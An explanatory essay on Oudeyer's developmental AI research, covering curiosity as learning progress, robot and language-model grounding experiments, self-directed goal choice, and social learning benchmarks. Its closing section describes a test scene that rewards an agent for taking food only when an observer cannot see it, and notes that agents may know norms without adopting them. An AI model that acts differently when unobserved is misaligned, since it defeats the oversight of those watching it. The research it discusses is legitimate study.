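# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer on child development and the limits of language models

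## How intelligence develops, on Oudeyer's account

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer is a research director at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where he studies curiosity and learning in children and machines. According to his *Short Bio*, he worked at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory from 1999 to 2007 and has headed Inria's Flowers team since 2008. His field, which he calls developmental AI, involves modeling how infants learn and building machines that learn in similar ways.

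Oudeyer uses two more familiar kinds of AI as points of comparison. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further on feedback or tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts to earn more of it. Oudeyer's team works with both, but in *Developmental AI*, the abstract of a talk, Oudeyer (2022) argued that machine learning still fell far short of children, who learn many everyday skills with little time and energy and without an engineer to set up each new task. He explained the difference with three ideas from developmental psychology: children set their own goals, they grow up among people whose language and culture become tools for their own thinking, and they learn through a body that acts on the world.

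### Intelligence and its niche

Oudeyer explains the reasoning behind this programme in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), an interview by Manfred Eppe, who works on robot learning at the University of Hamburg.

Oudeyer starts from the biological idea of an ecological niche, the environment and typical problems that a species' intelligence fits. Ants survive in extreme climates and chemical conditions that humans handle badly. Some animals live where sight is useless and depend on a sense of smell far better than ours. Humans would do poorly if judged by the problems ants face, and Oudeyer sees no reason in nature to prefer one standard to another. So there are many intelligences and no single ranking of them. In another interview that year (Vernet 2021, in *Mind of an AI*), he applied the point to earthworms, saying that a worm would be lost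 in human society and a human would do no better in soil.

Oudeyer rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence, which he describes as an imagined system that is good at everything and can solve problems of unbounded complexity. He says that no such thing exists, and that humans don't qualify because they are very bad at many problems. He prefers the term "human-like intelligence", and suspects that many people mean this when they say "general".

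That last remark narrows the disagreement. The niche argument counts against one scale for all possible problems, but not against the more modest idea of a machine that can do most of what people do. Someone who means only that by "general intelligence" can accept everything Oudeyer says about ants. His next premise, about what the human niche demands, matters more.

The rules of human social life keep changing. Societies invent tools, ideas and games and hand them on, so each generation of children meets a somewhat different world. Ants also have a rich social life, Oudeyer says, but no such cultural evolution. As people adapt to their culture, they also change it, and then have to adapt again. He concludes that a machine meant to be intelligent among people must keep learning to cope with this changing environment.

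The conclusion is conditional and leaves open how a machine should learn. A company that retrains a model on new text every few months also keeps it up to date with cultural change, although the company's staff then decide what the model learns and when. To show that a machine should learn as a child does, with a body, curiosity and companions, Oudeyer needs evidence that these ingredients actually contribute to development. Much of his research over two decades has aimed to provide it.

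### What he claims about the body

Eppe asked whether a chatbot, which has no real body, could be intelligent. Oudeyer declined to give a general answer. In his view, embodiment is "absolutely central" for some organisms in some environments but may matter less for others, so nobody can say that intelligence in general requires it.

Oudeyer is definite that the human body is part of the problem that intelligence solves, because people must control their limbs in a physical world full of objects and other people. The body is also part of the solution, because evolution shaped it in ways that make those problems easier. He argues that this affects language, since many meanings relate the things a body can do to the effects it can produce. "Heavy", for example, relates an object to the effort of lifting it. A system without a body like ours would therefore have great difficulty understanding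 language as humans do. He put it more strongly to Vernet, saying that a machine with no access to a body had no chance of interpreting sentences as we do.

Both statements depend on the comparison with humans. Oudeyer also told Vernet that language models can pick up statistical patterns from text and do astonishing things with them, and that for many industrial uses they need not understand sentences at all. A chatbot's fluency therefore does not disprove his claim. This caution also makes the claim hard to test, because success at a task does not show whether the system understood the words in a human way or succeeded some other way.

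### Curiosity as learning progress

Intrinsic motivation is a drive to explore or practise for its own sake, and curiosity is the main case. The skills that solve a hard problem often come from activities with no visible connection to it. Exploration can therefore be useful even though it looks wasteful from an evolutionary point of view, since it takes time and energy and often brings no food. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) gives the example of a baby of eight or nine months who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. If the baby simply tries to get closer to the box, he crawls to the foot of the cupboard and stretches out an arm but can't reach it. He does better to forget the sweets and play, because after a few months he will have learned to walk, push chairs about and climb on them, and can then reach the box.

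A curious learner still has to choose among activities, and the obvious rule, to go where the surprises are, works badly. A robot that seeks its largest prediction errors may run into a wall again and again, because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce. Oudeyer and his colleagues built their robots around learning progress instead: the rate at which a learner's errors fall, or its success rises, on an activity. In its simplest form,

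LP = average error in an earlier window − average error in a recent window.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task already mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A task that can be learned | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pure noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

A learner that seeks high error picks the noise and never leaves it, while one that seeks progress picks the learnable task. Once the progress-seeking learner has mastered that task, its error stops falling and its progress drops to zero, so a harder activity that was previously out of reach may now offer more progress. The learner therefore moves from easy to difficult activities without anyone having to specify the order in advance.

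The comparison works only within one kind of activity. If the learner switches from the learnable task, where its error is 0.40, to the mastered one, where it is 0.05, its error drops by 0.35 although it has learned nothing. To avoid this problem, the program in Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) divided the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and kept a separate list of errors for each. Within a region, it averaged roughly the last 25 errors and compared the result with the same average from 15 entries earlier.

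### An order that nobody programmed

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated robot with two wheels, a sound generator and a toy. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second band made it jump to the robot, so its distance was trivial to predict. Sounds in a third band left the toy still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels. The robot concentrated first on the second band, then on the third, and largely avoided the random one. Over 100 runs, it learned the wheel-dependent part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that chose its actions at random.

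The better-known experiment used a real machine, Sony's robot dog AIBO, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg to bash things, and crouch to bite. Its sensors could detect an object in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. One toy could be bitten and another bashed, but the program didn't specify which action worked on which toy. In the run the paper describes in detail, the robot began with random actions, then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions. Later it looked closely around one object, bit the right toy repeatedly, and finally bashed the right toy.

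Because a run on the real robot took most of a day, the three researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the playground on them and ran 200 further experiments in simulation. In 34% of the runs, the robot followed the full sequence, looking first, then biting and bashing clumsily before doing so successfully. It reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and a period of successful bashing in 78%.

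Nobody had programmed that order or rewarded either skill. But the researchers had supplied the actions, and the usual order matches the number of settings each one requires: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. The experiment shows that a search for progress can turn differences in difficulty into a curriculum, but not where the actions come from. Two thirds of the runs departed from the full sequence, which the researchers compared to variation among infants, some of whom crawl before they sit while others sit first. They stated that their system "is not a model of human development", and they expected a child's development to depend on several drives at once.

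On Oudeyer's website, *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development* describes a variant with a second, "adult" robot that imitated the learner's sounds whenever the learner looked at it. The learner typically turned to the toys first and to vocal exchanges with the adult last. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* (Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2014) then examines speech more fully. Infants squeal and growl in their first three months, make vowel-like sounds from about three to seven months, and then babble in syllables. The language they hear begins to shape their sounds noticeably only at around ten months.

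The simulated learner controlled a synthesiser modelled on the human vocal tract. It set itself a target sound, tried to produce it, measured how close it came, and favoured targets on which it was improving. The experiment was run nine times, with 240,000 vocalisations in each run. In seven runs the learner started with a mixture of silence and unarticulated sounds, and in seven it produced mostly unarticulated sounds in the second stage. It produced mostly articulated sounds in the third stage of four runs and in the second stage of two others. In a further experiment the learner could also try to imitate two adult sounds, and it chose between imitation and its own targets by the same measure of progress. Imitation brought no progress at first, so the learner practised alone. It turned to imitation once it had the basic skills, and imitated less after it could reproduce the adult sounds.

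This looks much like the infant record, but some of the likeness was built into the model. The simulated vocal tract is silent at rest, which favours silence in the first stage. The adult sounds suited the learner's vocal tract exactly, whereas an infant has to translate from a much larger one, and the simulated adult never responded to the learner. The model yields a testable prediction that infants who hear simple sounds such as growls should show the influence of their surroundings earlier than infants who hear ordinary syllables.

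### A test on adults

Experiments with robots built to seek learning progress cannot show that people seek it too. For *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, including Oudeyer, recruited 400 adults online and analysed the choices of 382. Participants guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters came from four families. In the easiest, one visible feature decided the answer; in the next, one feature mattered and another was a distraction; in the third, two features mattered together. In the fourth, the answers were random and could not be learned. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants chose which family to play in each of 250 further rounds. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test, and told the other 186 to choose as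 they liked.

The team then asked which rule best accounted for the choices. Its model gave each family a value,

value = w₁ × percent correct + w₂ × learning progress,

where percent correct covered the last 15 guesses on that family and learning progress was the change between the earlier and later parts of that stretch. The weights w₁ and w₂ differed from person to person. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of those who did not, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. People seem to attend to how well they are doing and also to whether they are getting better.

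The results also support the contrast between noise and progress. Among participants whose choices followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong. The latter group drifted towards the random monsters. An instruction to learn strengthened this tendency, as the group that expected a test spent 37% of its choices on the random family, against 23% in the free group. Because the researchers sorted people by the choices they had made and did not assign them a strategy, attention to progress may have helped people learn, or better learners may attend to it more.

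The larger gap in the evidence for Oudeyer's account of childhood is that no infants took part. The participants were between 19 and 71 years old and played for about an hour, with instant feedback on every guess. Adults tracked their progress in this game, which makes it plausible that infants do something similar but does not prove it. It is even weaker evidence that tracking progress over months produces the stages of early development.

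Independent work supports the finding about adults. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments and found that they tended to stay where they were learning faster. *The Curious U*, a 2025 theoretical paper, points out that the theory has no single agreed formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be sub-optimal and that the size of the change should count, whatever its direction. Under the 2007 formula, a sudden rise in errors makes an activity unattractive, even though it may mean that something has changed and needs to be learned again. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, a chapter Oudeyer co-wrote, treat learning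 progress as complementary to other accounts of curiosity that stress uncertainty, emotion or awareness of one's own knowledge.

### Agents that set their own goals

The AIBO robot looked for better predictions, while the vocal learner set itself targets and tried to hit them. Oudeyer's later work builds on the vocal learner's approach. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey he co-wrote, formalises this approach by defining a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of what the agent is to achieve and R is a function that measures its progress.

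In standard reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies one reward function, and the agent learns the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. In multi-goal reinforcement learning, the engineer supplies many goals, each with its own reward function, and a single agent learns to reach any of them on request, such as putting a block wherever the experimenter specifies. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") represents, chooses and pursues its own goals, and scores its own attempts. The AIBO robot was not autotelic by this definition, because it had no goals in this sense. The vocal learner comes much closer, although its programmers had fixed the range of sounds from which it drew its targets.

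A robot that chooses its own goals can reach an engineer's goal faster than one trained on that goal alone. Oudeyer describes an experiment by Sébastien Forestier and colleagues in which a humanoid robot could move a ball only by pushing a joystick, which drove a toy crane, which pushed the ball. Standard reinforcement learning, rewarded only for moving the ball, would not learn the task in any reasonable time, because random arm movements hardly ever push the joystick in the right way and so earn no reward. Forestier's robot instead set itself goals for its hand and for every object around it, and practised those on which it was making progress. It started with its hand and knocked the joystick by accident. It could then make progress with the joystick, so it practised that, which led it to the crane and, within a few hours, to the ball, although nobody had given the ball priority over the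 other objects.

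## Grounding and self-chosen goals: what language models lack

Forestier's robot learned about the joystick by moving it, and chose what to practise next. A large language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, on a schedule that engineers set. Oudeyer has named three things that such a model lacks. In *AI Acculturation for All*, an essay for general readers, Oudeyer (2026) wrote that AI systems have no body and "have not discovered the world by interacting with it". In *Generative AI as cultural transmission technology*, Oudeyer (2025) called them incapable of metacognition, by which he meant evaluating their own uncertainties. The third claim, about goals, comes from *MAGELLAN*, a paper he co-wrote, in which Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) stated that LLM agents "lack the autotelic mechanisms" they would need in a large space of goals.

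The two essays describe the AI systems that the public uses. The MAGELLAN paper describes research agents that had already learned by acting in an environment, and reports that they still lacked a way to choose their goals. Oudeyer's own team has tried to fill some of these gaps, and its experiments help show which ones are fundamental.

### What functional grounding means

In the June 2026 essay, Oudeyer imagines telling a chatbot that you want to wash your car and that the car wash is 150 metres away, then asking whether to walk or drive. He writes that the answer can be absurd. (Advice to walk, for instance, would leave the car at home.) He doesn't say which models fail or how often, so the example only illustrates how a fluent answer may have little connection to what would happen if someone followed it.

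In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), including Oudeyer, argued that text-trained models lack functional grounding. Functional grounding means fitting a model's use of language to an environment through action, so that the model can predict what happens there and reach goals. They gave three reasons for the lack: predicting the next word does not directly reward solving problems in an environment, the model cannot intervene to find out what causes what, and it does not learn from the results of its own actions.

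An agent has functional grounding to the extent that it can predict and control events, whether or not it consciously understands or experiences anything. This is different from linking the word "dog" to the sight of a dog, which a system can learn from captioned photographs. Functional grounding does not require a body, since the environment may be a simulation in which the agent perceives and acts through text alone. The sentence from June 2026 therefore contains two separate claims, because a model without a body might still discover a world by interacting with it.

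### Learning a text world by acting in it

Carta and colleagues tested that possibility with a method they named GLAM. The agent acts in BabyAI-Text, where a program describes a room on a grid in sentences. It has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which opens a door if the agent has the right key.

At each step the program writes a prompt containing the possible commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. The model does not write a free answer. It calculates how probable each command would be as a continuation of the prompt, by multiplying the probabilities of the command's words:

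P(command | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × …

The method rescales the probabilities of the six commands so that they add up to 1, then uses them to pick a command at random. If "go forward" has a probability of 0.03 and the six commands together have 0.06, the agent goes forward half the time. The program carries out the command, describes the new situation, and gives a reward if the agent has reached its goal. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the whole model so that commands that led to more reward than expected become more probable in similar situations.

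Developers had already used the same algorithm to train chatbots on human ratings. There, the reward comes from a model of what people prefer, and no outside world responds to what the chatbot writes. In GLAM, the reward depends on what happens in the environment, such as whether the agent unlocked the door.

The researchers used Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, which was small even in 2023. In a room with eight irrelevant objects, the model had to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another, pick one up and then go to another, or unlock a door. It succeeded in 80% of attempts after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. The same network without pretraining on text was below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a small network that researchers often use for text games. A third agent, which received coded symbols instead of sentences to make learning easier, almost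 reached 40%.

Flan-T5 had evidently picked up something from text that helped it learn quickly in the room. Acting seems to have helped too. On the simplest task, going to an object, the GLAM agent succeeded 82% of the time. A model trained to imitate 400,000 moves by a program that never failed reached 73%, with a margin of error of seven points. This is modest evidence that learning by trial and error works better than learning by example.

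The agent handled new objects well. Unfamiliar nouns such as "tree" did not affect its success, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered it by only 13%. Other changes nearly eliminated the gains from its training.

| Change | Success after GLAM | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A new combination: pick up one object, then another | 12% | 7% for Flan-T5 before training, 5% for random commands |
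| Synonyms for the commands, such as "move ahead" | 12% | 1% for Flan-T5 before training |
| The go-to task in French | 2% | 30% for random commands |

Aissi, Romac, Oudeyer and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) that even the layout of the prompt affected performance. They wrote the same information in four formats, including separate lines, tags and ordinary prose. On a set of household tasks, Flan-T5 models trained on one format succeeded more than 90% of the time in that format, but their success fell by about 30% in another. The researchers also compared the models' internal representations, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two different situations in the same format scored above 0.99, while the same situation in two formats scored between 0.38 and 0.54.

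Aissi and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a training term that made the model's representations of the same situation more similar across formats. Their smallest model then succeeded 92% of the time in a format it hadn't been trained on, compared with 77% for a model given ordinary training on all four. Accuracy on questions about how many objects were in a given place rose even more, from 13% after ordinary training in one format to 52%. GLAM's success rates had therefore overstated its functional grounding, since an agent could reach its goals and still have learned little about its surroundings.

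These results are out of date as measures of what AI can do, but they still show that a language model without a body can learn from the consequences of its own actions, and that such learning can be very narrow.

### Whether words can refer without a body

Oudeyer's team judges grounding by what an agent can do. Philosophers have asked whether a model's words are about anything, apart from the meaning human readers give them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that LLMs can have this basic connection to the world, which they call referential grounding. They distinguish it from four other uses of "grounding", including sensorimotor grounding, the link between a word and the experience of seeing, touching or moving. Oudeyer's point about the word "heavy" concerns this link.

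On the theory they adopt, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A state's function comes from its history, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is the reason hearts have persisted. Error is possible because a state can fail to perform its function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that LLMs can meet both conditions. Text carries information about fires because people who had seen fires wrote some of it. That connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and they can still talk about it. The function comes from training, because when developers reward factually accurate answers, they favour internal states that track the facts. The two philosophers suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. They cite a network that was trained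 only to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered a piece in that record, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

In their view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. The robot SayCan used a language model to plan its actions, but the model never changed when those actions succeeded or failed, so the robot's body added nothing to the model's grounding. By this standard, GLAM's text world did more to ground Flan-T5 than SayCan's body did to ground its language model.

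In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) objects that the theory works for animals but fails for LLMs. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites a preprint from February 2026.) A frog's eye detects flies because frogs that missed flies went hungry, so the animal that detects the flies also suffers from its mistakes. An LLM's training selects for text that satisfies human raters, so the model is connected to the world only through them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an LLM to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

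The two sides agree on how LLMs are made but disagree about whether a borrowed connection to the world counts as grounding. Cojocariu's objection is strongest against a chatbot trained on ratings and weakest against GLAM, where success depends on the environment. He could reply that GLAM's environment, BabyAI-Text, is itself made of text and that the agent has nothing at stake in it. But then grounding would require something closer to being alive than to interacting with a world, and an engineer could not provide that by adding interaction.

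The dispute leaves Oudeyer with the narrower claim that LLMs don't understand words as people do. That claim survives because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not argue that LLMs understand language, and they do not attribute to a model any experience of lifting something heavy. The broader claim that LLMs have no grounding of any kind, which some of the language in the GLAM paper suggests, is doubtful.

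### Letting a model choose what to practise

The program drew each of the GLAM agent's tasks at random, whereas Gaven and colleagues let their agent choose its own goals. Their text world, Little-Zoo, contains furniture, water, plants and animals, and the agent can pick things up or try to grow them. Growing an animal takes several steps. The agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water, for example, because it needs water to obtain plants. Each goal combines an instruction with a scene, which gives about 20 million goals. The main experiment used 25,000 of them, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore.

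A learner that picks goals at random wastes most of its time here. In Oudeyer's theory, a learner should practise where its progress is greatest, but progress is hard to measure over so many goals. The agent had 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal, so a separate record for each goal fills up slowly. Stopping to test the agent on every goal would take too long. Researchers could sort the goals into groups, but they would then be doing part of the agent's work.

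MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. This predictor learns from recent successes and failures. Because it comes to represent similar goals in similar ways, success at growing one plant also raises its estimate for others. The program stores earlier versions of the predictor and calculates, for each goal,

progress = | predicted success now − predicted success earlier |.

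Because of the absolute value, the agent also practices goals it is forgetting how to reach, much as Chartouny and colleagues recommend. The agent chooses goals in proportion to this number, but makes some choices at random. The random share falls from all choices at the start to a fifth at the end.

The researchers ran the experiment eight times with a Flan-T5 model of 248 million parameters. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without expert-defined groups. An agent that kept separate records never mastered the carnivores. An agent given expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, partly because a single group held all the impossible goals and the agent could quickly dismiss it. When the researchers replaced every goal with a new one while the agent was making rapid progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN did about as well as the method with expert-defined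 groups.

An LLM can therefore direct its own practice, but this one chose from a list of goals that the researchers had written. The environment determined whether it succeeded, and its preference for progress was programmed in. A fully autotelic agent would also come up with its own goals and score its own attempts. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to real-world settings.

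In both GLAM and MAGELLAN, further training gave a language model part of what its training on text had not. This is evidence against treating Oudeyer's list as a set of permanent limits, but it does not show whether the much larger models of late 2026 still have these gaps.

### Reaching a goal and choosing one

Oudeyer acknowledges that larger models are far better at reaching goals that people set for them. In the June 2026 essay, he wrote that current systems could pass the best universities' entrance exams in mathematics or physics, and that someone who cannot program can produce reasonably functional software by chatting with them.

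These abilities weaken one argument for self-chosen goals. The experiment with Forestier's robot suggested that learners need to set their own goals to reach distant ones, yet language models have learned to solve hard problems without choosing what to practise. But passing an exam does not show that a model can choose its own goals, because the examiners wrote the questions and decided which answers were correct.

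Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, make the same distinction between answering questions and coming up with good ones, and find that developers have concentrated on answering. They argue that current LLM agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions it expects to learn from, and retains what it has learned beyond the immediate context. In open-ended settings, it must also decide what to investigate. For instance, a curious agent studying a new material would run the experiment that best separates its rival hypotheses, while an ordinary agent might generate many hypotheses and test them in any order.

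It is fairly easy to get an LLM to produce a goal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) added a step in which the agent writes itself a task before it starts work. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left that step out in *Is this machine playing?*. They put 13 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours and gave them no task. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could move, jump, and carry or throw objects. Every hour, the island and the agent's working context were reset, but the agent kept its notes.

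The agents climbed hills, built towers, spelled out a name in blocks and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also learned from these activities. The researchers later gave each agent an hour to build as many five-block towers as it could. The island starts with enough blocks for two. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of 13 newcomers. The experienced agents did this by throwing a rock hard enough to create new blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known.

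This is the best evidence here against the claim that LLMs do not choose their own goals, though it is limited. Nobody suggested bowling to the agents, but each had a file in its workspace that described it as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.

The agents also meet several of the conditions that Amayuelas and colleagues set. They made predictions, tested them and kept the results in their notes. It is less clear that they chose activities based on what they could learn from them. One spent its last 15 hours arranging the same few objects in a different pattern every hour, and another drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. A learner guided by learning progress should have moved on once it had little left to learn from the activity.

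### Whether models know what they know

Oudeyer bases his claim about metacognition on how developers train language models. He argues that the models learn to produce probable answers and answers that human raters like, so they have no built-in notion of true and false. Their confident tone leads students to overestimate them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also applies here, because raters who reward accuracy give training an imperfect standard of truth.

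MAGELLAN, which appeared a month before the English version of Oudeyer's essay, is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its predictor estimates the agent's own competence, which Gaven and colleagues describe as a form of metacognitive monitoring. On goals the agent had never practised, the predictions missed the true success rate by 11 percentage points on average, although the error reached 30 points for carnivores. The predictor worked poorly when the researchers kept its language model fixed and trained only the small network on top. The ability came from training on the agent's own successes and failures rather than from learning from text, at least in this small model. This fits a weaker version of Oudeyer's claim.

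The island agents, which ran on a far larger model, had a mixed record. One celebrated a juggling run of 50 catches, then checked the timing, realised that the blocks had never left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Another concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because it was aerodynamic, although the island's physics has no air. A third wrote in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built some of the worst towers in the group until the researchers deleted the note.

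## Learning from other people, and child development as a yardstick for AI

Some of the agents on the simulated island played bowling, which they could not have learned from anything on the island. The language model behind them had learned about it from text written by people. Four years earlier, *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) had argued that agents which choose their own goals need human culture to learn what their surroundings can't teach them. Oudeyer was one of the paper's four authors.

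Colas and colleagues contrasted the developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky. Piaget showed that children set their own goals and learn by acting on the physical world, and the first autotelic agents were modelled on this idea. These agents built their goals from what they had already experienced, so the goals stayed concrete and familiar. A typical goal was to make the camera image match a target image. Vygotsky thought that our most impressive abilities begin as exchanges with other people, which a child then turns into tools for thinking alone, a process he called internalisation. Colas and colleagues argued that an agent which internalised language could grasp abstract goals, such as sorting objects by size, and imagine goals it had never seen anyone reach.

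They claim that some abilities need language to develop, not that all thought happens in language. They accept that animals and infants who cannot yet speak think in complex ways.

### From a caregiver's hint to inner speech

Suppose a small girl is building a pyramid of blocks with her father, who tells her to put the big one at the bottom. At first he does most of the work. Later he only hands her blocks, then only makes suggestions, and finally just nods. The psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues called this scaffolding, meaning help that fits what the learner can almost do alone and that the helper withdraws as she improves. When the girl next builds by herself, she may say "big one first" out loud, which psychologists call private speech. With practice she shortens the phrase and stops saying it aloud, and it becomes inner speech. On Vygotsky's account, she has built a model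 of her father's help and can now supply it herself.

A machine could go through something similar. It first learns to act on instructions from a person. A second part of the program, a plan generator, then learns to write such instructions and passes them to the part that moves the blocks, so the machine guides itself with complete sentences. A program comes closest to silent inner speech when it practises describing or explaining during training but need not produce a sentence when it acts. The practice still changes its internal representations. In odd-one-out puzzles, learning to generate explanations helped a program learn about causes and relations.

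Colas and colleagues also describe IMAGINE, an agent that receives descriptions of what it has done and recombines them into new goals. If it knows "feed the plant" and "grasp the cat", it can form the goal "feed the cat". Cats and plants need different things, but bringing the cat something is a sensible first attempt.

Each of these systems reproduces one piece of Vygotsky's sequence. Colas and colleagues acknowledged that only a few agents in 2022 generated any language for themselves. The comparison also leaves out much of what the father does. He watches his daughter and adjusts his help to suit her, while a plan generator can learn from a fixed set of examples.

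### Language models as culture models

In the 2022 paper, Colas and his three co-authors gave large language models a supporting role, as imperfect "cultural models" that a developing agent could consult. The agent might ask where people keep knives, what an action would probably cause, or which goal to try next, then test the answer by acting on it. Testing mattered because culture can mislead as well as help. Belief in an Earth-centred universe, for example, long delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred model. The researchers therefore wanted agents to be able to correct their cultural models from experience and share the corrections.

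In his 2025 essay, Oudeyer used almost the same phrase to describe generative AI. He wrote that these systems compress the regularities in their training data and in the ratings people give them, then reproduce and amplify them. These regularities include facts, stereotypes, values, norms and ideas about what is interesting. His description no longer includes the agent that was supposed to check the model against the world. In his June 2026 essay, Oudeyer gave that job to the human user, advising users to question an AI as an investigative journalist would and to compare its answers with other sources.

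The description explains well why current systems give such similar answers, which Oudeyer considers a fault. He says they often offer a flowing river when asked for a metaphor about time. The description is less good at explaining what a model learns by acting, because after its training in the text world, Flan-T5 could do things there that it had not learned from anyone's writing.

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, holds a similar view. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, she compared generative AI to print and libraries, as a way of getting information from other people. She too rejects the idea of a single general intelligence. But she distinguishes cultural technologies from intelligent agents, such as kittens, whereas Colas and colleagues wanted to build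 an agent around a culture model. She is also more sceptical than Oudeyer about reasoning models, which she said find patterns in the steps people have written down and reproduce them. Oudeyer's 2025 essay credits language models with "a relatively powerful form of generalisation" on exercises they have never seen.

### The SocialAI School

A machine must be able to follow what people are doing before it can learn from them. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023), which Oudeyer co-wrote, presents a set of small worlds for testing this ability. It draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work for skills that emerge at around nine months or soon after: working out what another person sees, sharing attention, understanding pointing, imitating, and swapping roles in a joint activity. It also uses Bruner's ideas of scaffolding and formats, which are routines such as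 peek-a-boo whose stable structure makes an exchange easier to learn.

One scene copies an experiment in which 14-month-olds found a hidden toy by following an adult's pointing finger. The agent is in a grid room with two boxes and a scripted character called the peer. One box gives access to an apple. The agent has to make eye contact with the peer, who then moves into line with the right box and points to it. If the agent opens the wrong box, both boxes lock and it can't get the apple.

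Kovač and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents to follow a peer's pointing, using five kinds of object, including boxes and levers. The agents also learned to use a door, but with only one door and no peer in the room. They succeeded 95.2% of the time in training, but only 45.2% of the time when the peer pointed to one of two doors, about what guessing would achieve. They had learned to respond to pointing at the five kinds of object, but not a general meaning of pointing that they could apply to doors.

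The agents did no better at swapping roles. Children who have played one part in a two-person game learn the other part faster. But an agent that had played one part learned the other slightly more slowly than an agent that had practised the same movements alone, probably because it had got used to waiting for its partner.

Training on easier versions of a task did help. In one test the agent had to make eye contact, ask for help and then follow hints such as "hot" and "cold". Agents that trained only on this full task never mastered it, but those that also trained on easier versions did, and they learned fastest when the peer sometimes fetched the apple for them. This was a crude form of scaffolding, since the program mixed easy and hard versions until the agent reached a set success rate, then used only the hard ones.

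The researchers also translated two scenes into text and tested six language models on them. In one, the peer named the colour of the correct box. GPT-4 succeeded in 75% of 20 attempts after seeing five worked examples, and no other model exceeded 25%. When the examples showed the peer helping with other objects, such as levers, GPT-4's score fell to 55%, a difference of four attempts. Kovač and colleagues presented the experiment as a demonstration. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a model from late 2026 would probably solve these scenes easily.

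### Knowing a norm and adopting it

Colas and colleagues predicted that agents immersed in human culture "will learn about our cultural norms, values, customs, interests, and thought processes". They also expected exposure to language to align agents better with human values. The second claim needs more support than the first, because a person can know a norm thoroughly without accepting it, like a con artist who relies on knowing what other people consider honest.

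One SocialAI scene illustrates the same point by rewarding the agent for eating an apple only if its peer does not see it do so. The scene resembles an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee took food only when a dominant one could not see it. To succeed, the agent must work out what someone else can see. Children need this skill, among others, to enter a culture, but here the agent uses it to steal.

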